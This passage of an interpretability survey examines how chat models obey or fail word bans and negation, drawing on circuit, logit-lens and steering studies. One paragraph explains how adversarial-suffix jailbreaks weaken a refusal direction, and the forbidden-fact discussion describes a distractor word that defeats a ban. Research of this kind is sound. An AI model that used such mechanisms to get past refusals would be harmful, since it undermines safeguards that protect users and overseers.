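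Research on refusal is a closer parallel because it used Llama-2-7b-chat. Arditi reports that patching six attention heads at one position was enough to make the model refuse. Yet removing the refusal heads from a run on a harmful request didn't stop the model from refusing, so other pathways must lead to the same result. Refusal looks as scattered as word suppression when counted in heads. But subtracting the heads' average signal, which is a single vector, did get the model to answer. Later work by Arditi's team traced refusal to one direction in the residual stream.

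That direction also helps explain jailbreaks that add a string of odd-looking text after a harmful request. The direction stays strong at the tokens of the request itself, which come before the added text and so can't be affected by it. At the tokens that close the user's turn, just before the reply begins, it weakens greatly, and far more than it does with random text of the same length. This pattern would have been hard to see by counting attention heads. The string seems to block the signal on its way to the place where the model starts its answer.

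Word suppression can't be reduced to one direction in the same way, because the model has to suppress a different word each time. A simple mechanism would need at least two parts, one that represents which word is forbidden and one that lowers that word's logit.

### Tracing attention through features

The features that sparse autoencoders find offer a way to look for those parts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use them to explain why a head attends where it does. If each position's vector is a sum of features, a head's attention score before the softmax splits into one term for every pair of features:

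$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j \left(u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the position the head attends from, $g_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the position it attends to, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. Sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs most increase the head's attention.

In one case this revealed a simple operation behind several behaviours. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends more when the stated property fits the object, and another when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

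Feature-level tracing doesn't always simplify the explanation. In a sentence where the model has to repeat the name "Aunt Mary Sue", the relevant heads attend to the token that follows "Mary" and, independently, to names of aunts and uncles. They also have a general tendency to attend to names. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification. Better units of analysis may separate a head's heuristics without reducing their number.

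A description of a head that seems complete can also miss quirks in its behavior. The feature pairs for the head that links the two tokens of a year suggest that it should respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one, it attended strongly only to those up to 1986, even though it was one of the cleanest heads they had found. An explanation that predicts every output would have to account for this cutoff.

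Another of their heads attends from the name of a country to places that don't belong with it. In 98% of 185 test sentences, the head attended more from the country to a single foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern is hard to see in ordinary text. In one example, the head attended from "Ivory" to the unrelated word "a", partly because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia there. Similar copying is one possible reason that L31H27, a head in Llama-2, barely attends to the forbidden word.

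Several newer methods address the same problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable components and shows how much of an attention score they leave unexplained. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals behind a head's attention using a single run on one prompt. Working from one prompt could help here, because a ranking averaged over thousands of prompts may combine several simple mechanisms into one that looks disorderly.

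Some of the disorder may also come from training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, it took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attention-based links between features. This shows that a network can do similar work with less disorder, although explaining the retrained network doesn't explain the original.

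No one appears to have used these tools on the forbidden fact task. The nearest attempt is by Candussio and colleagues, who looked for features of forbidden words in Gemma 3 4B. They gave the model the Italian for "The forbidden word is:" followed by each word, and read the features at that word in layer 29 of 34. Features from such a late layer can show how the model represents the word, but explaining a head like L18H9 would require features from the layers that supply its queries and keys.

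A short feature-level account of L18H9 might explain both obedience and the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head's score for a word rises by 3 if the instruction forbids it, by 2 if it matches the coming answer, and by 2 if it is one of a few words, such as "California", that always attract the head's attention. In the attacked prompt, "floor" scores 3 and "California" scores 4, so "California" gets 2.7 times as much attention.

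Adding "from California" to a prompt about LeBron James's sport could distinguish the last two terms. A head that responds to a match with the answer should attend little to "California", while a head with a fixed bias toward the word should still attend to it.

The four MLP layers would still need explaining, but they may now be easier to explain than the attention layers. Luger and colleagues note that transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using interpretable features, already reproduce much of the layer's computation. Attention layers have no equally good counterpart.

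## Suppressing a word versus building an alternative to it

Most of the evidence so far describes Llama-2 lowering the forbidden word's score until another word scores higher. A network could also avoid a word by raising the score of an alternative above it. The most direct comparison of these two possibilities comes from research on ordinary negation, the effect of "not" in a sentence.

Zhou and colleagues studied unfinished sentences of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under their suppression hypothesis, the model promotes words related to X, here animal names, and then suppresses those that are Y, here amphibians. Under their construction hypothesis, the model first builds a vector for "not an amphibian". This vector and the information about "animal" then promote correct answers such as "dog".

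Either process could produce "dog", so the answer alone can't tell us which one the model used.

### Why adding up evidence can't produce "not"

Much of factual recall works by addition. In an example from *Summing Up the Facts*, "Colosseum" raises the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome", while "country" raises the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" scores highest because it gets both contributions, which are independent of each other.

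Zhou and colleagues point out that negation doesn't fit this pattern. "Not" can come before any concept, so on its own it doesn't favour any particular answer.

A short calculation shows the problem. Suppose "amphibian" favours "frog" over "dog" by $d$ logits, and "mammal" favours "dog" over "frog" by the same amount. If "not" only adds a contribution of its own, it shifts the difference between "frog" and "dog" by the same constant $c$ in every sentence. The model then needs

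$$d + c < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -d + c > 0$$

to answer "dog" after "not an amphibian" and "frog" after "not a mammal". The first condition requires $c < -d$ and the second requires $c > d$. No number satisfies both when $d$ is positive, so the effect of "not" has to depend on the word it negates.

Both hypotheses allow for this. A suppressing head could attend to "amphibian" only when "not" precedes it, and its OV circuit could then lower the logits of amphibian names. Alternatively, a later layer could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a vector that neither word produces alone.

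### Models respond to "not" but often give the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues made 648 pairs of prompts by writing 81 questions by hand, using GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and putting each question into four templates. In each pair, one prompt contains a negation such as "not" and the other is positive, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a".

The test covered six open models of about 7 billion parameters, all without chat training. A model got a prompt right if it gave the correct answer a higher logit than one wrong alternative. The models were right on 91.8% to 96.5% of the positive prompts but only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

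The models did respond to the negation, however. Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which negation shifts the logits towards the right answer, and found it was between 95.1% and 97.8%.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because a shift of any size counts. A model that prefers "frog" by 6 logits after "indeed" and by 5.9 after "not" counts as sensitive to the negation, but it still answers "frog". Still, the average shift in every model was larger than in any of 500 repetitions with randomly chosen answer words, so the shifts aren't just noise.

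### Shortcut heads and the attention-sink ablation

Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to "shortcut heads", their term for attention heads in the middle and late layers that promote words associated with Y even when the sentence negates Y. For example, if Y is "amphibian", these heads promote "frog".

They tested this with an ablation that lets a head attend only to the current token and the first token of the prompt. The head can no longer bring in information from other positions, but the MLP layers still process whatever is already at the current position.

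Heads often attend to the first token, a marker that carries no information about the question, when the input lacks the pattern they respond to. Researchers call a token that absorbs attention in this way an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the first token, where the vector it reads is so small that the head adds very little to the residual stream.

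In Zhou and colleagues' prompts, the last position already gave 63.9% to 79.5% of its attention to the first and current tokens, so the ablation should disrupt the network less than setting a head's output to zero. But these averages include many idle heads, and the change could be much larger for the heads that matter.

The researchers applied the ablation to every attention layer from a chosen starting point to the end of the network. These are the results for the starting layer that worked best in each model:

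| Model | Accuracy on positive prompts | Accuracy on negated prompts | Negated, after ablation | First layer ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

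These gains are good evidence that late attention contributes to the errors. They are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best starting layer using the same prompts. Even after the ablation, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads in these layers can't be the only cause.

Skipping the late layers altogether with the logit lens helped less in all six models. In Llama-3.1, it raised accuracy to only 53.6%. One likely reason is that it also removes the late MLP layers, which seem to help with negation.

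The shortcuts appear early in training. In saved versions of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%. The Pythia models showed a similar dip on the John and Mary task.

### From "not" to the answer

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues tested each step of the relay that carries "not" to Y and then to the last position.

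First, they looked for a direction in the residual stream at the last token of Y that separates negated prompts from positive ones. By layer 4, they could tell the two apart almost perfectly on held-out prompts. This shows only that the vector for "amphibian" contains some information about an earlier word.

The researchers looked for the layers that carry the result to the last position. They replaced the attention output at that position with the output from the matching positive prompt, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model switched to the wrong answer. They also applied the attention-sink ablation a few layers at a time. Both methods pointed to layers around layer 14 in Llama. Ablating attention there sharply reduced accuracy, whereas ablating it around layer 17 improved accuracy. The shortcut heads therefore come soon after the heads that handle negation correctly.

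Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to read the attention outputs of the middle layers. When Y was "gas", the output promoted "solid", and when Y was "in Asia", it promoted "America". They then had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. It found a word related to "not Y" in at least one layer for over 80% of the examples. Among the most suppressed words, it found one related to Y for over 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the models both suppress Y and construct an alternative, but rely more on construction.

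The gap between 80% and 30% probably overstates the difference. The judge had 90 promoted words to choose from in each example, and any word incompatible with Y counted as "not Y". Far more words are incompatible with "gas" than are closely related to it. "Gas" and "solid" are also associated with each other, so a head that reads "gas" might promote "solid" even without a negation. The same count on the positive prompts would show how often this happens, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it.

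The count can also miss suppression. If a head simply stops retrieving "frog", the word loses support without appearing among the most suppressed words.

In the last step, MLP layers from roughly layer 17 to layer 25 promote the final answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for these layers by measuring how much each one favours the correct answer over the wrong one:

$$C(x, P) = \big\langle W_U^{\top}\,\text{LayerNorm}(x),\; W_U(y_-) - W_U(y_+) \big\rangle$$

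In the paper's notation, $x$ is a component's output on prompt $P$, $y_-$ is the correct answer to the negated prompt ("dog") and $y_+$ is the correct answer to the positive one ("frog"). The researchers subtracted each layer's score on the positive prompt from its score on the negated prompt, and repeated the comparison using the negated prompt with attention ablated. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of the highest-scoring layers into features.

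This feature-level evidence is limited. The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of about 20 examples and found 13 interpretable features that promoted suitable words, across 8 of the examples. In the other examples, they couldn't interpret the features, or the autoencoder's own error accounted for the whole effect.

Even a clear feature doesn't prove that the model constructed "not Y". For example, one feature promotes "Windows" and ".exe" when the prompt asks for operating systems that are not open source. But a general Windows feature would do the same whenever the model was about to answer "Windows", regardless of how it reached that answer.

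### Suppression in chat models

Later work on chat-trained models found more suppression. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" changes the vector at the last position in much the same way whatever the question. In layer 22, individual changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change. Subtracting the mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

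A signal that is nearly the same for every question can't specify "Paris" as the answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" It seems to encode something closer to "avoid the usual answer", with later layers producing the replacement. The result is less clear in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, subtracting the mean change at layer 24 had almost no effect. Subtraction had the most effect at layer 13, close to the layer that Zhou and colleagues identified.

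In Gemma, some later attention heads retrieve the original answer less strongly after "not", and others promote the whole category of answers. Certain MLP neurons then promote particular candidates in that category. These neurons tend to promote similar candidates even when the original answer differs, so the model is suppressing the original answer and promoting a stock replacement rather than building an alternative to fit each question.

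Suppression also looks like the larger effect. Yoon and colleagues selected 256 neurons and doubled the change that "not" causes in them. The log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 nats and that of the replacement by 1.06 nats. If the neurons worked mainly by promoting the replacement, its probability should have risen.

The type of answer usually stays the same under negation. When the eight models that Yoon and colleagues tested changed their answers, the new answer belonged to the same category 87.2% to 97.8% of the time. This fits an older argument by Hermann and colleagues, cited in *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020), that "not red" is still a colour, so negation should change only part of a word's vector.

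The clearest case of suppression comes from a task that doesn't use the word "not". In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, without repeats. At each step, the MLP layers promote all three answers, including those already given. From layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits, and the MLP layers strengthen the effect. Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct, so we don't know whether the process is the same when a model knows less about the subject.

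### Which account fits the forbidden fact task

In the forbidden fact task, Llama-2 falls back on its next-ranked candidate, such as "Tennis" when "Football" is forbidden, which suggests that it suppresses the forbidden word rather than building an alternative. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the suppressor heads are mainly responsible for the change in answer. If the model built a representation of "a sport other than football", that representation might favour some sports over others and change their ranking.

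Wang and colleagues say the pattern is reliable but don't report how often it holds. A representation that raised every other sport equally would also leave "Tennis" as the highest-ranked alternative. Their patching scores can't rule this out because they use log-odds, which fall whether "Football" goes down or its competitors go up. The OV circuits of the top heads do suppress the words they read, but this doesn't explain what the seven MLP layers and the heads that barely attend to the forbidden word do.

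*Semantic Gravity Wells* provides evidence for suppression in a different chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model obeys a ban on a word it would otherwise almost certainly output, attention in the last layer lowers the word's logit by 1.2, but the MLP layer still raises it by 9.7. When the model disobeys, the MLP layer raises it by 12.4. That 2.7-logit difference is larger than the entire reduction from attention, so obedience may depend more on weaker promotion of the word than on suppression. The study doesn't measure how much each layer promotes other answers, so it can't rule out that the model builds an alternative.

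The negation study by Zhou and colleagues and the forbidden fact task differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Zhou and colleagues used models trained only to predict text, while Llama-2-chat had also learned to follow instructions.

The tasks also differ. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* distinguishes negation, which changes what would make a sentence true, from an instruction to keep something out of the output. "An animal that is not an amphibian" describes a set of animals, and "dog" is a true answer. A ban on "California" doesn't change where the bridge is, so a model that built "a state other than California" would represent something false about the bridge.

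A third difference seems especially important. In the forbidden fact task, the prompt contains the exact word to avoid, so a head can read "California" and write its negative. The word "frog" doesn't appear in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". To suppress it, the model first has to work out that frogs are amphibians. The four studies line up with this difference:

| Study | What the model must avoid | Is it in the text so far? | Main mechanism |
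|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A named word | Yes | Heads that lower the word |
| Yan and Jia | Answers it has already given | Yes | Attention and MLP layers that lower those answers |
| Yoon and colleagues | The usual answer to a question | Usually not | Weaker retrieval and a stock replacement |
| Zhou and colleagues | Every member of a category | Usually not | Promotion of words related to "not Y" |

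This pattern is suggestive, but the studies also used different models and methods.

"California" also has no natural opposite. *Can We Prepare to Negate?* describes a theory that people understand "The door is not open" by thinking directly of a closed door. "The dress was not red" leaves the colour unknown, so in this theory people first imagine a red dress. "Not California" is more like the dress example, since it leaves 49 other states.

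Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience in support of construction, including *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024). But in a commentary on that study, *“Not” in the brain and behavior*, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) explain that people first interpret a negated adjective as if it weren't negated, then move towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it. This sounds at least as much like weakening the original meaning as like building a new one.

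### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Researchers could test the two accounts by splitting the log-odds of the forbidden answer $a$ into two parts:

$$\text{log-odds}(a) = (x_a - \bar{x}) - \Big(\ln \sum_{j \neq a} e^{x_j} - \bar{x}\Big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average logit of a fixed set of unrelated words. The first part measures the network's support for "California", and the second measures its support for the alternatives. Without $\bar{x}$, adding the same amount to every logit would change each part, even though it changes no probabilities.

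The experiment would repeat first-order patching on the bridge prompts and record both parts of the log-odds for each component. If the model only suppresses "California", nearly all of the drop in log-odds should appear in the first part. If it only constructs an alternative, the drop should come from a rise in the second part as the logits of other states increase.

A second measurement would check whether the ban changes the order of the alternatives. In one of their Taboo conditions, Candussio and colleagues block forbidden words by setting their logits to minus infinity, which suppresses those words and does nothing else. Researchers could block "California" and its variants the same way in the prompt that forbids "floor", then compare the top answer with the one the model gives when the prompt forbids "California". If the answers match across thousands of facts, the ban does little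 to the ranking of the alternatives. If the ban keeps producing the same few states, the model is probably promoting stock replacements, as Gemma does.

In Taboo, banning words in the prompt seems to have side effects. When Gemma 3 4B gave clues, the target was among a Gemma judge's ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of cards if the words were blocked during generation, and 11.3% if they were banned in the prompt. The difference is about 11 of 194 cards, so this is weak evidence. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model overly cautious and its clues less informative.

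As a last step, researchers could vary the wording within a single chat model, comparing "Name a US state that is not California" with "Name a US state, but you are not allowed to say California". If the first prompt raises the scores of other states and the second mainly lowers the score of "California", then negating a word and forbidding it have different effects even in the same model. A third prompt could forbid "the state that contains Los Angeles" without naming it. A head that works by reading the forbidden word and writing its negative could not work directly on this prompt, so the model would have to identify California first or avoid it in some other way.

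## Why models sometimes say the forbidden word anyway

We can learn little about failed bans from the Llama-2 experiments, because Wang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the ban cut the odds of the answer at least a hundredfold. Explaining the failures would require a study that also includes the other prompts.

Shailesh Rana ran such a study in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, using the small open chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans) or "The capital of France is ___" (Paris). The full instruction for the first example was "Answer with one word. Do not use the word 'beans' in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

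The study's main finding is that the more likely the model is to say a word without a ban, the more often a ban on that word fails. The study is more useful for predicting these failures than for explaining them.

### Semantic pressure

Rana calls this inclination semantic pressure. It is the probability that the model would answer with the word if the prompt didn't forbid it. A model can spell the same word with different tokens, so the definition adds up every token sequence $s$ that spells the word $X$:

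$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S(X)} \prod_{i=1}^{|s|} P(s_i \mid \text{context}, s_{<i})$$

Suppose the model gives the single token "Paris" a probability of 80% and "PAR" a probability of 2%, with a 50% chance that "IS" follows "PAR". The pressure from these two spellings is 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.81.

The sum is a probability only if the sequences don't overlap. Here they do, because Rana counts both "Paris" and "Paris." with a full stop. Every answer that starts with "Paris." also starts with "Paris", so the sum includes it twice. In one example, the paper reports that banning "Real" as the name of Brazil's currency lowers the word's probability by 0.92, to 0.82, which implies an impossible starting probability of 1.74. Double counting may explain this error.

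The violation rate rises from 9% at the lowest pressures to 46% at the highest. Rana fitted this curve to the results:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.40 + 2.27\,P_0)}}$$

At a pressure of 0.1, the term in the inner brackets is −2.17 and the predicted rate is 10.2%. At 0.9 it is −0.36, which gives 41.2%. Both predictions are fairly close to the observed rates. The curve does worse in between, as the study's own figures show:

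| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,193 | 9.1% | 10.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 162 | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 103 | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 126 | 20.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 916 | 46.3% | 41.2% |

The observed violation rate stays near 20% as pressure rises from 0.2 to 0.8, then more than doubles. Only 391 of the 2,500 prompts fall in that middle range, so the curve mostly connects two large groups at the ends. Rana reports that pressure explains 78% of the variance in violation rates. The five averages in the table give about 80%, so the 78% probably describes averages over many prompts. Predicting whether the model will break the ban on a single prompt is much harder.

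Rana also concludes that higher pressure causes more violations. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Rana compared different prompts and didn't vary the pressure on any one of them. A ban on the last word of an idiom might fail more often for some other reason, such as the lack of a sensible alternative. Still, a causal link is plausible, because if a ban lowers a word's log-odds by a roughly fixed amount, a word that starts far ahead will more often remain the most likely next word.

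Even at the highest pressures, the model gives the forbidden word only 46% of the time with the ban, whereas it would give it at least 80% of the time without the ban.

When a model is unlikely to mention something anyway, a ban can look almost perfectly effective. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati asked Llama-3.1-8B for short descriptions, for instance of an arctic environment. Without further instruction, the model mentioned the concept being tested (a white bear, in the arctic example) in 10.0% of outputs. Telling it not to mention the concept reduced this to zero. With 136 prompts per condition, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

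*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports a similar success with an AI companion in actual use. Its instructions forbade poetic language and listed particular words. The companion used those words 9 to 15 times less often, per character, than in text it wrote without the ban. The instructions also forbade ellipses, but the companion was worse at avoiding them, and they still appeared in 13.0% of its replies to users. The developers had strengthened the ban twice during testing in response to the companion's writing, so the final result is weak evidence of how well a first attempt would work.

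### What differs inside the network when a ban fails

Using the logit lens, Rana found that the forbidden word's probability in Qwen starts to differ between failures and successes in layers 21 to 27, the last seven of the model's 28 layers. Through layer 20, the word had a probability below 0.01% whether or not the model went on to say it. The earlier layers may still play a part, since the logit lens can only show information that already lines up with output words. By the last layer, the ban had lowered the word's average probability from 71% to 66% in failures, and from 30% to 8% in successes.

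Rana also measured how much each part of the last layer changes the forbidden word's probability when the prompt contains the ban:

| Outcome | Attention | MLP layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model avoids the word | −0.048 | +0.097 | +0.049 |
| The model says the word | −0.132 | +0.386 | +0.254 |

Attention lowers the forbidden word's probability whether the ban succeeds or fails, and by this measure it lowers it more when the ban fails. But the MLP layer raises the probability about four times as much in failures as in successes, which far outweighs the extra suppression from attention.

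This doesn't prove that the MLP layer causes the failure, because the comparison doesn't hold semantic pressure constant. The words in the failures were much more likely to begin with, so the MLP layer might promote them more strongly even if the ban had the same effect in both groups. Comparing each prompt's MLP output with and without the ban would settle this.

The figures also don't establish that attention suppresses the word more strongly in failures, because they are changes in probability, which depend on the word's starting probability as well as the strength of the suppression. If a word starts at 50%, lowering its logit by 0.8 reduces its probability by 19 percentage points, but if it starts at 5%, lowering its logit by 1.2 reduces its probability by only 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues used log-odds to avoid this problem.

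For high-pressure prompts, Rana also patched the residual stream from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. On average, patching layers before layer 23 made the word less likely, while patching layers after it made the word more likely. Rana concluded that layers 23 to 27 cause the failures.

But an average that mixes failures with successes can't show what is distinctive about the failures. The rise in the last layer is unsurprising, because replacing the whole vector there gives the prediction the model makes without the ban. The rise therefore shows only that the ban lowers the word's probability on average. The drop in the early layers is harder to interpret. A vector from a shorter prompt with no ban may fit badly into the run with the ban, which could make any specific answer less likely.

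### Whether naming the word makes the model say it

An instruction not to say "Paris" puts "Paris" in the prompt. Language models tend to repeat recent words from the prompt, so naming the forbidden word might prime the model to say it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana attributes 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) to this priming.

Rana classified a failure as priming if the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not", or if the ban raised the word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete the idiom "By the ___" without saying "book". It gave "book" 30% of its attention within the instruction and "do not" 11%, and it answered "book".

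This attention pattern also appears in successes. For high-pressure words, the forbidden word received 20.5% of the attention within the instruction in failures and 20.0% in successes, while "do not" received about 14% in both. A typical success would also meet the attention criterion, so meeting it is weak evidence that priming caused a failure.

Attention to the forbidden word shouldn't predict failure, for two reasons. Suppressor heads and copying heads both attend to the word, with opposite effects. Suppression may also require little attention from the last position to "do not". In the studies of negation by Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues, earlier layers had already passed the effect of "not" to other words in the sentence. If bans work similarly, a head that attends only to "Paris" can still receive the information that the instruction forbids it.

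Naming the forbidden word could still backfire on some prompts. "By the ___" has many possible endings, so an instruction that mentions "book" is a strong hint about the expected one. This would be a kind of priming, but it depends on the model not already having the answer. If the model already gives "Paris" a 99% probability, naming it in the instruction adds no useful information.

If models say a forbidden word because the prompt names it, describing the word instead should help. Rana recommends instructions such as "Avoid the word that rhymes with 'ferris'" but leaves testing them to future work. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested bans that describe a concept without naming it. Both these and bans that named the concept reduced mentions to zero. Neither kind had an advantage, but the study's low-pressure prompts couldn't have shown much of one.

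### Ironic rebound and the problem of the baseline

People who try to suppress a thought can end up having it more often, an effect psychologists call "ironic rebound." The classic example is trying not to think of a white bear. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

The researchers built about 5,000 prompts that state a topic, forbid a word and then include as many as 1,024 tokens of distracting text. For example, a prompt might ask for a text about farm animals, forbid "sheep", and continue with sentences about cows and pigs. The distracting text was related to the topic, grammatical filler, or a restatement of the surrounding text. The researchers then measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one.

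Their main measure is

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{forbidden} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the distracting text, ranked from 0 to 1 within each model, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of the forbidden word when the text is longest ($\ell \ge 0.95$). A positive value, which Mann and colleagues call rebound, means the word is more likely than in this baseline. Nearly all the models showed rebound soon after the instruction. Text related to the topic generally produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest.

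The baseline prompts contain the ban too. The researchers assume that a long enough distraction wears the instruction out and reveals the model's natural probability of saying the word. But the natural probability may itself change as the text gets longer. "Sheep" is a likely word just after a request to write about a farm, and a less likely one a thousand tokens later. With invented numbers, a ban can suppress the word at every length and still appear to cause a rebound:

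| Log-probability of "sheep" (base 2) | Short distraction | Long distraction |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | −5 | −15 |
| "Do not mention sheep" | −7 | −15.5 |

In this example, $\Delta s$ after the short distraction is −7 − (−15.5) = +8.5 bits, which would count as a strong rebound even though the ban has made "sheep" a quarter as likely as it would otherwise have been.

A true rebound requires the word to be more likely with the ban than without it, at the same length. Mann and colleagues define a score for exactly this comparison:

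$$S(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X \mid \text{neutral}, L) - \log p(X \mid \text{ban}, L)\big]$$

A negative score would show that the ban had backfired. They also included matched prompts without the ban, so they could have calculated it. But their tables and regressions report $\Delta s$, which can't distinguish a rebound from an ordinary mention whose influence fades.

The timing looks more like fading. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distraction type, the effect falls to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the length scale. This is also hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that rebound intensifies with longer distractions. Some of the decline comes from the measure itself, because $\Delta s$ is defined to average zero over the longest prompts.

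Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, have no chat training, so we wouldn't expect them to treat "do not mention sheep" as an instruction. For these models, a rise after the ban may reflect only their tendency to repeat recent words. GPT-OSS-20B, which has chat training, showed little or no rebound and sometimes the reverse. Mann and colleagues suspect its training data or architecture explains the difference.

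Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested for a strict white-bear effect, using probes on the models' internal vectors, and didn't consistently find it.

### Middle layers or late layers

Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. They classified 26.7% of the heads as raising the probability, 29.7% as lowering it and 43.7% as neutral. Most effects were tiny, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The most extreme heads changed the word's logit by up to 4.

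Layers 0 to 7 mostly suppressed the word. The strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17, around the middle of this 32-layer model. Rana, by contrast, found that failures and successes diverge in the last quarter of Qwen.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods measure different things. The logit lens and the breakdown of the last layer show where the network writes the word into the output. Disabling a head also captures its effects through later layers. Suppose a head in layer 14 copies "sheep" from the instruction to the last position, and an MLP layer near the end of the network turns that into a high score for "sheep". Disabling the head would remove the high score, so Mann and colleagues would trace the effect to layer 14, while the logit lens would show the word's probability rising only near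 the end.

The tasks also differ. In Rana's high-pressure prompts, the model has to retrieve or complete an answer, and the late MLP layers would promote that answer even if the instruction never mentioned it. In the farm prompts, the forbidden word is only one of many that could come up, and the prompt itself is an important source of it, so attention heads that copy from the prompt should matter more. The models differ too, so comparing layer numbers directly can mislead.

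It's unclear whether the amplifying heads respond to the ban. An ordinary copying head would make "sheep" more likely after both "Do mention sheep" and "Do not mention sheep". The same question applies to the components in Llama-2 that make the forbidden answer more likely. Running the ablations on both instructions, and repeating Rana's measurements on the same model, would show how much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in method.

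### Strengthening a ban by changing the activations

If a written ban is too weak, researchers can try to reinforce it by adding a vector to the residual stream as the model writes. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tried this with many kinds of instruction, including word bans. They ran a set of requests with and without an instruction and averaged the difference at the last token:

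$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(x_i^{+} - x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer when request $i$ includes the instruction, and $x_i$ is the same vector when the instruction is left out. The researchers scale $v$ to a suitable length and add it at every position when the model answers a new request.

When a vector built from instructions to leave out a word was read through the unembedding matrix, the forbidden word had one of the highest scores. Adding that vector would have made the model more likely to say the word. Subtracting a vector built from instructions to include the word instead significantly reduced how often Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B used it, both with and without a written ban.

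In one example, a user asks for the steps to document something in SAP, a business software package, and forbids the word "step". The unmodified model writes "By following these steps", but when the vector is subtracted, it writes "By following this comprehensive guide".

The failed version is some of the best evidence that a ban puts the forbidden word into the model's internal state in a form that could promote it. One way to understand the result is to split each vector into two parts:

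$$v_{\text{exclude}} \approx m_w + n \qquad v_{\text{include}} \approx m_w + r$$

The part $m_w$ comes from mentioning the word $w$, $n$ represents the ban, and $r$ represents the request. If $n$ is much the same for every word, like the nearly uniform effect of "not" that Yoon and colleagues found in Gemma, it can't suppress "step" in particular. Adding $v_{\text{exclude}}$ then mainly adds the effect of mentioning "step", and subtracting $v_{\text{include}}$ removes that effect.

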